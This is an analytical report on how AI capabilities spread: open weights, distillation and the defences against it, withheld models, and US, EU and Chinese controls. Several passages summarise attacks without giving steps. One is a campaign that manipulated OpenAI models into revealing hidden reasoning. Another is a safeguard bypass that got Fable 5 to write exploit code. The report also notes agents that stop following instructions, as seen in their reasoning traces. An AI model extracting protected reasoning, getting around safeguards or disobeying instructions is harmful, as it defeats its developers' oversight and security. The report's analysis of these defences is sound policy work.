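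*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) adds that universities can barely get access to the best AI systems, although their research made many of those systems possible. Others object to letting the leading companies write the rules. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that the commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that safety rules for open models could protect the largest companies from competition (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

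The main weakness of the case that diffusion spreads power is that weights are of limited use without computing power. With the chips it was using at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have run very roughly 80,000 copies of Kimi K3, while a university might be able to run one. Bostrom expected that if everyone had the same algorithms, power would depend more on who owned the computers, so openness could favour governments and wealthy companies over newcomers. Open-weight models also come from a few developers, who can stop releasing them.

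Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Developers who build on the same published code may reproduce the same flaw, so the systems could be less varied than they look.

Companies can provide some of the benefits of openness without releasing weights. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and Amodei wants the law to require this of all frontier companies. These evaluators can see unreleased models and internal safety practices, which published weights don't reveal. But there are few of them, and they need the company's permission until such a law exists. They also can't help a customer or country that loses access to the model.

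### Amodei's position on open weights

In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, after reports that American officials were considering such a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that legitimate American businesses were unlikely to be the criminals he worried about.

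Amodei's greatest fear was also about concentrated power. He worried that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, might build more capable models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. The government could do this whether or not it published the weights. Amodei thought the most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

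He therefore asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the July letter that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He wanted tests to settle such questions before release.

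Anthropic would profit from a longer American lead, but that does not show that the argument is wrong. A more serious problem is that fear of a rival's victory is a reason to take risks. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team accepts more danger to win if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1). Chinese leaders may have similar fears about the United States.

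Amodei argues that export controls can preserve enough of a lead for American companies to slow down safely, while the American and Chinese governments cooperate on safety. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would have American companies go as slowly as they could without losing.

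## What developers withhold, and how much time it buys

A developer can also try to lengthen its lead by withholding its methods, its models or the most useful part of its models' answers. It is fairly easy to find out how long a company withheld something, but much harder to tell whether this slowed anyone down.

### Unpublished methods

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report contained test results but left out the model's size, design, training data and training compute. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. That July, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a detailed account of the design, which OpenAI never confirmed.

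Rivals needed about a year to catch up with GPT-4, whose design OpenAI kept secret. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook the best version of GPT-4 in March 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' blind votes. DeepMind had needed only seven months to beat GPT-3, whose design OpenAI published. But GPT-4 was also far more expensive to train, so rivals would have needed longer even with full instructions, and how much of the delay was due to secrecy is guesswork.

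Cottier estimated that knowing GPT-3's training settings saved a follower about 8% of the computing cost of replicating the model (90% interval: 1–20%). He thought that if OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished its largest model about two months sooner, but Meta would have gained only two weeks because it had more engineers and experience. Withholding code therefore seems to slow weak followers more than strong ones. Keeping a new idea secret could delay followers longer than this, since GPT-3 posed no major algorithmic puzzles. Even so, DeepSeek developed its own method for building a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI announced o1.

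Google's AI researchers had long published their work, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews and introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. The rules made it harder for the company to keep researchers, who build their careers on publications, and some left. The embargo delays only rivals who would have relied on the paper, and nobody has measured how much time it gained.

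### What Anthropic redacted and OpenAI published

By 2026 companies also had to decide how much to reveal about their use of AI in their own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff from the nonprofit METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews with employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

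Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and report where they depended on redacted evidence, but it found some of that evidence hard to describe without revealing it.

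A small difference in the estimated research speedup can matter for safety. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR could draw attention to this only because Anthropic had shown it the private version. METR (2026) agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

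Outsiders cannot tell how much time, if any, the redactions gained for Anthropic. Its closest rivals also use AI in their research and may have learned the same things.

Later in November, OpenAI published its record of how well its pretrained models predict text. The data show that progress sped up but not how OpenAI achieved this, so a rival learns mainly that pretraining can still improve quickly. That may be enough to justify a larger budget. OpenAI gave away less than Anthropic might have by publishing METR's evidence, which apparently included details that others could use. Anthropic has since published similar curves for its own models.

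### Models held back

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text generator that it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so it published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. But in August, two recent Brown University graduates released a model of the same size. They had trained it by following OpenAI's paper, and the computing cost about $50,000. Their release shortened the delay in public access to this capability from nine months to about six. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean that the delay had helped people prepare, or that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

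From 7 April 2026, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5, a model of similar general ability with safeguards against misuse, became available to the public 63 days later.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August and waited about two weeks before publishing the weights, citing safety. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety for such a delay. The delay itself was not unusual. Moonshot AI waited 11 days after launch to publish the weights of Kimi K3 and 12 days to publish those of K3.1 Pro.

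Companies may also use a model internally without releasing it. Anthropic's August risk report mentioned an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could do the work of the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The commentary suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to accelerate other developers. Rivals cannot train on its answers while it stays private, but Anthropic can use it to build the next model.

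### When others matched Mythos Preview

The time it took others to reach Mythos Preview's level depends on the test.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Other model | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI (general ability) | About 161, estimated range 158–166 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 16 days |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 57.2% | GPT-5.5, 40.7% | Less than a month |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 57.2% | GLM-5.3, 54.4% | Just over four months through the API, nearly five for the weights |

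OpenAI almost immediately matched Mythos Preview in general ability, within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 was still well behind on ExploitBench, but by late July the leading American models averaged well above Mythos Preview's score.

GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, though different testers produced the two scores. Before April's large advances, open-weight models had trailed in hacking by 4 to 7 months, according to AISI. GLM-5.3's lag was at the short end of that range.

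Anthropic's restriction probably did not slow OpenAI, which must already have been well into developing GPT-5.5. It could have slowed Z.ai by making Mythos Preview's answers harder to train on. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Z.ai, which it calls Zhipu, of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models anyway. The restriction's documented benefit is the large number of flaws that defenders found during their head start, while any delay to rivals is only inferred.

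### Making answers harder to copy

A company that sells access to a model has to give customers the model's answers. It can withhold the parts most useful for training, try to stop anyone from collecting answers in bulk, or alter the answers so that a model trained on them learns less.

The reasoning trace is usually the most valuable part of a model's output to imitators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the full trace and show users a summary. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that Anthropic measured the difference by training student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, or 43 fewer repairs.

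Some users try to get around this protection. In September, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from OpenAI, described an operation, first seen in early July, that manipulated OpenAI's models into repeating their hidden reasoning. The operators did not break the company's encryption or get into its databases.

Unusual patterns of use can reveal a distillation campaign even when each request looks harmless. A data analyst might ask Claude for one careful report, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. The accounts may also share payment methods or send requests at coordinated times. Companies that resell access make these patterns harder to see by mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. In February, Anthropic described one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts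 at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic began sharing technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which fraudsters had used most often.

Altering answers is harder to do without harming customers. One technique, antidistillation sampling, changes the teacher model's word choices to make its answers less useful for training other models, but this also makes the answers worse for customers who aren't training a model.

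In October Anthropic described how it had made the hidden reasoning harder to extract. One measure prevented newer accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation and then sending the stored reasoning back to the model. A classifier, a program that sorts requests, blocked those it identified as attempts to obtain the reasoning. Accounts that kept trying faced lower usage limits, and Anthropic charged them for blocked requests. Anthropic said it also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

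### How well the defences work

Anthropic estimated that these measures had cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. It told Reuters that the number of reasoning tokens extracted had fallen by the same proportion (*Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI reported a larger improvement in its own tests, where attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

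These figures are probably good evidence that known methods work less well. They are weaker evidence about new methods, because a company can count only the extraction it notices and test only the attacks it thinks of. Even a small amount of continued extraction can be useful. Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in September, and a 99% cut would still leave about 230,000. The s1 researchers considerably improved a model's mathematics with only 1,000 reasoning traces, although a company would want far more for a broadly capable model.

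*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious doubt. Earlier studies, including some by AI companies, tested a student model right after it had trained on the teacher's answers. A real competitor would then continue with reinforcement learning, so Javaheri and colleagues did too.

Researchers tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher model's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. A teacher that normally solved 80 problems out of 100 would solve 72 at the weakest setting. Students trained on the altered answers did worse at first, but at the two weaker settings reinforcement learning closed nearly all the gap. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher had become almost useless. The researchers doubt that any company would accept even a 10% loss.

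Releasing only summaries protected models no better in their tests. They found that after reinforcement learning, a student model could gain about as much from summaries and answers produced by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as from full traces.

This can happen because reinforcement learning can build on only a few successful attempts, and even imperfect copied material can help a student model produce them.

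O'Shei reports that OpenAI's student models, by contrast, still did better with exact traces than with summaries after light reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested coding and defensive security, while Javaheri and colleagues tested mathematics on student models with at most 3 billion weights. OpenAI's students may also have had less reinforcement learning, so the two results are compatible. Hiding the full traces may still hold back a competitor that trains a large model for long, complicated tasks. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that companies may do better with defences that examine many requests together, because a summary that helps an honest customer also helps a distiller.

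Distillers can also switch to another teacher model. Moonshot began using Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their protections, according to a Reuters report cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work and that recent Google and Meta releases were attractive substitutes. If Moonshot used Meta's Muse Spark Open, it could run the downloaded weights on its own computers, where Meta could not hide the model's reasoning or ban an account. Because distillers can switch, Anthropic has urged other companies to adopt similar defences.

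### The cost to ordinary customers

Honest developers also have to adapt to the restrictions. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing its older parts with a summary, or change which tools the model can use halfway through a task. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that such changes may now cause an error. Developers can discard the affected reasoning and continue, but the model may then write many more tokens, which they have to pay for. Anthropic offers other ways to make common changes, and users of its own apps do not have to do anything.

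The company first applied the rule only to API accounts created since 31 August, where it saw the most abuse. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it extended the rule to all API accounts. It also stopped accounts from reading reasoning created by unrelated accounts. This protects private information if someone leaks a conversation, but it can slow down people who switch accounts during a task.

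Anthropic says the classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, so a developer who sent a million legitimate requests could expect fewer than 1,000 to be blocked. Since 24 September, developers have also had to pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who wanted to buy trillions of tokens. At the prices of its mid-range Sonnet models, each trillion tokens would bring in between $3 million (if all were input) and $15 million (if all were output). This is a real sacrifice, but Anthropic might lose more if those customers used the tokens to build a competing product.

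### The delay to GLM-5.5

The best public evidence that the defences delayed a particular model concerns Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The company had planned to release it in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th, according to two unnamed people cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. One of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

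The report does not specify how many weeks the safeguards delayed the project. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. Training a much larger model than before can easily lead to engineering problems, so the project might have been late even without the safeguards.

An American chip rule could delay the launch further. Since 19 November, data centres outside China have needed a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The rule came too late to be the main reason for missing a November release, but one of the sources said it could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Any delay from the chip rule should be counted separately from the delay caused by distillation defences.

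The evidence of delay is less specific for Moonshot. One person said safeguards had slowed the company but did not name a model that had missed its release date because of them. Kimi K4 may be postponed to mid-2027, but only if Moonshot loses its overseas computing power, so the possible delay is not evidence about distillation defences.

Two unnamed people support the claim that GLM-5.5 was late, and one of them supports the claim that safeguards contributed to the delay. Concluding that the Chinese industry as a whole slowed down requires a larger inference. That conclusion would be easier to judge if companies published how their training plans changed, but few would want to document their use of American models.

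### Objections to secrecy

Hidden reasoning makes it harder for customers to supervise their AI agents. O’Shei argues that the reasoning trace, though not always reliable, often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A customer who could read it might stop the agent before it deleted important files. Customers also pay for the reasoning tokens, so O’Shei objects to companies treating them as trade secrets.

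OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning traces partly so that it could monitor them unaltered. A company that shows every trace to customers has an incentive to train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. This is a good argument for not polishing the traces, but hiding them means that only the company can read them. Outside researchers can study full traces from open-weight models instead, but those models are usually months behind, which makes it harder to find problems that appear only in the newest systems.

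A restriction that serves safety often serves a developer's commercial interest too. Anthropic's defences may keep dangerous abilities away from developers with weaker safeguards, and they also protect its sales. Its redactions may slow a dangerous race, but they also keep the public from seeing evidence of how fast the company itself is moving. The safety argument may still hold, but these mixed motives make it unwise to let the company alone decide what outsiders may see.

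Anthropic avoided part of this problem by showing METR evidence withheld from the public. METR took no payment for the work and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know where the public evidence is incomplete.

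## What governments have done to limit diffusion

Governments can restrict what companies and other countries buy, download or rent, whereas a company can protect only its own models. The United States has used such restrictions more than any other country, because American companies build the leading models and design most of the chips used to train them.

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

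In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first export controls on AI model weights. Companies would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model to many countries if it was trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, according to the bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered certain weights that foreign companies produced with American chips, and it limited how many advanced chips most countries could import.

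The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, however much compute it had used. A licence requirement can't stop the spread of a file that anyone can download, and a foreign buyer gains little from a closed model that is worse than a free one. The exemption for closed models also meant that the controls would cover fewer of them each time a better open model appeared. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could move their weights almost anywhere without a licence. The controls applied to the weights themselves, so foreign customers could still use a model through an API.

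Companies had until 15 May to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The administration said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

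The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, supported open models but left the decision to release weights to developers. It argued that open models were strategically valuable because they could become global standards in business and research. It recommended giving startups and universities better access to computing power to build on them. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, so American policy at the time was to let weights spread while restricting the hardware.

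### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

Eleven months later, the same administration restricted an American model much more tightly than Biden's rule would have. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

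Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

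The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, this bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result.

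On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

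The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department treated use of a model through an API as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The order also relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

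The department often sends letters like this to chip exporters, usually about particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. It also noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had named a supply chain risk in February. That speculation became somewhat less plausible when the government made a similar demand of OpenAI.

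### The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. The government had never previously asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

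CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, ran further tests, and OpenAI released GPT 5.6 to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a source who called this a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was formally correct, because an executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing. The order instead set up a voluntary system in which companies offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. But the government had just forced a competitor's model off the market, which gave OpenAI good reason to volunteer.

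In August the White House completed the framework for this voluntary testing but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review, and that the framework does not restrict open models after release. Chinese developers have little reason to take part.

The restrictions held back two American models for two to three weeks. That gave the government some time for testing, but it is short compared with the months open-weight models usually take to catch up.

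### The proposal to bar Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were again considering ways to keep Chinese models such as K3 out of American companies. In 2025 they had discussed several proposals, including an order that would let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had blocked all of these proposals, but some of those colleagues had since left.

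According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, senior officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. There was no single published proposal.

The blacklist would have been the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list mainly restricts what companies may supply to a listed firm and does not by itself make it illegal to download the firm's files, although Axios wrote that adding a Chinese developer to it would effectively cut off American access. Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025, but Americans could still download GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. A ban on hosting would have affected American users much more.

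Technology companies responded with the open letter of 24 July in support of open weights. It began with 179 signatories, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also from Just Security, notes that the letter did not mention China. The administration already supported American open models, so the signatories were defending something that officials were not attacking. In practice, open weights and Chinese AI were hard to treat as separate issues, because most of the best open-weight models were Chinese.

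Most signatories also had money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services.

The administration backed off and focused on making American models more competitive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports no new Entity List action against the Chinese developers by mid-October.

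### Limits on the government's own use

In late July the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek, but it did not make the order public until 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. China's commerce ministry said that the United States was stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies (Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

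Congress considered broader limits. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or any software built on them. Zhou points out that this could prevent an American software company from selling to the government because of a Chinese model deep inside its product. A section of the Senate's defence bill would ban ten Chinese developers' models from the Department of Defense, along with models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

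Such rules are hard to apply because a company can rename and adapt a downloaded model. Cursor did not at first disclose that it had built its coding model on Kimi K2.5. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office complains that defence contractors use Cursor's tools to write military software. Distillation is even harder to detect because the student model may share no weights with the teacher.

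In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. They compared the use of these models with that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They also cited public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, the attack is stronger evidence of actual harm than any yet published about GLM-5.3, but it doesn't show that the attacker would have failed with an American or European model.

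### Measures against distillation

In its memorandum on distillation, dated 23 April 2026, the White House promised to work with American AI companies to identify distillation campaigns against them, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).

In July, US officials tried to distinguish acceptable distillation from theft. Kratsios, who wrote the memorandum, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but said that large-scale covert distillation was unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). The talks in Chengdu the same month produced no firm Chinese commitments.

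Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Because of the June order, Fable 5 had been available for only about three days in June and 15 in July before K3's launch on 16 July. A well-organised company can collect many of a model's answers in 18 days and use them late in post-training, but Fable 5 could hardly have contributed to the earlier stages of K3's development.

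Congress had at least two bills on the subject by October. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports H.R. 8283, a House bill on the theft of AI models, and argues that the bill would give American companies more time to develop models safely. A bipartisan bill would have NIST, the government's standards agency, develop guidance on countering distillation. One of its sponsors said that staying ahead was incredibly expensive and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

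### Theft or breach of terms

Breach of contract is the simplest legal claim against a distiller, because OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to train competing models on their output. But suing may achieve little in practice. The customer may be a reseller that used a false name, and an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment in China.

Copyright does little to prevent distillation. American law protects only works with human authors, so text that a model wrote by itself generally has no copyright. The developer may own rights in the model's weights or code, but a distiller doesn't copy those.

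Trade secret law is more promising for AI companies. It forbids obtaining a secret by improper means, including misrepresentation, but allows reverse-engineering a lawfully acquired product. A distiller can argue that answers sold to the public are not secret, but in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) a federal appeals court ruled that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A court might see a language model differently from a database. A company that used fake accounts and tricked a model into revealing hidden reasoning would be in a much weaker position than one that paid for ordinary answers under its own name.

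Critics also object that American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over this. Training on copyrighted articles and training on a rival model's answers raise different legal questions, but the similarity makes it harder for American companies to win sympathy.

The American government can impose trade restrictions without first winning a lawsuit. On 21 October China's commerce ministry protested against recent American sanctions over alleged trade secret theft. Its statement did not name the companies or mention distillation.

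### Remote access to chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia first responded by selling slightly weaker versions there that met the rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these, the H800, which the United States had also barred from sale to China by then. Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. According to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times, one company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

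The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of such rented computing power. It does not prevent Chinese companies from using chips they already have at home, and it does not affect the release of model weights.

People familiar with Moonshot AI told Reuters that the company normally releases a major model every six months, but expects this to take a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. If the leaders improve steadily and each major Moonshot model is three months behind the frontier on release, a six-month cycle means that its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. A 12-month cycle would let the lag reach 15 months and raise the average to nine.

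The real effect could be larger, because a company with less compute might also build weaker models. It could be smaller if Moonshot keeps improving existing models between major releases, as it did with K3.1 Pro, or if another Chinese company releases a better model in the meantime. Moonshot may also obtain licences for some of its use.

Data centre operators in Asia already seem to be responding to the rule. The Business Times reported that they were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19. Prices can fall for other reasons, so the drop is only weak evidence that Chinese companies have lost access.

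### European and Chinese rules on open release

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, including open ones, since August 2025. Developers must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a genuinely open licence is exempt from this requirement, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

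The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Developers of these models must test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. The European Commission has also said that a licence is not open if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires separate commercial agreements, so Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify.

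Europe thus allows open release but treats the most powerful open models much like closed ones. It is difficult to decide which models those are. The table compares the compute estimates given earlier with the European threshold and the one from the withdrawn American rule.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10<sup>25</sup> (EU)? | Above 10<sup>26</sup> (US rule of 2025)? |
|---|---|---|---|
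| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| Apertus (70 billion weights) | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K2.5 falls below both thresholds, although it scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would also have fallen below the American threshold. A compute threshold becomes less effective as followers learn to train good models with less compute, so it tends not to cover the models that diffusion produces. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but somebody first has to recognise the danger.

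China requires providers of chatbots offered to its own public to assess the chatbots' security and register them with the authorities. It has not publicly restricted the release of model weights, and in November the House committees still said only that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access.

### Whether such limits can work

National rules do little to restrain developers in other countries. While the June order kept Fable 5 from Anthropic's customers, they could still use Kimi K2.7. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the August framework suggested the administration was more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

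The usual reply is that the United States can influence foreign developers by controlling access to the chips they need. Restricting only American models can also be useful if they are the first to have a dangerous ability, because defenders then have time to prepare before others catch up.

A government also cannot recall weights after release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls a ban on downloadable models nearly impossible to enforce. But a ban could still have an effect without removing every copy, because few organisations own the hardware to run K3. Most American businesses that use it need a hosting or cloud company, and the government can regulate those. Such a ban would reduce American dependence on Chinese models but do much less against criminals, who can rent computers abroad or run smaller models at home.

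Controls may also encourage other countries to build their own chips and models. China had made semiconductors a priority in its industrial policy by 2015, well before the chip controls, but the controls probably strengthened that ambition. Supporters of the controls can point out that Moonshot still expects serious delays without American chips, four years after the first restrictions. This is good evidence that Chinese substitutes are not yet adequate, but it does not show how long that will last.

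The objection may be more serious for America's allies, who had been more willing to rely on American models. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. Senator Cotton's office argues in its letter that customers around the world should build on American models so that the United States can set standards. Those customers have less reason to do so if the US government can cut them off without notice.
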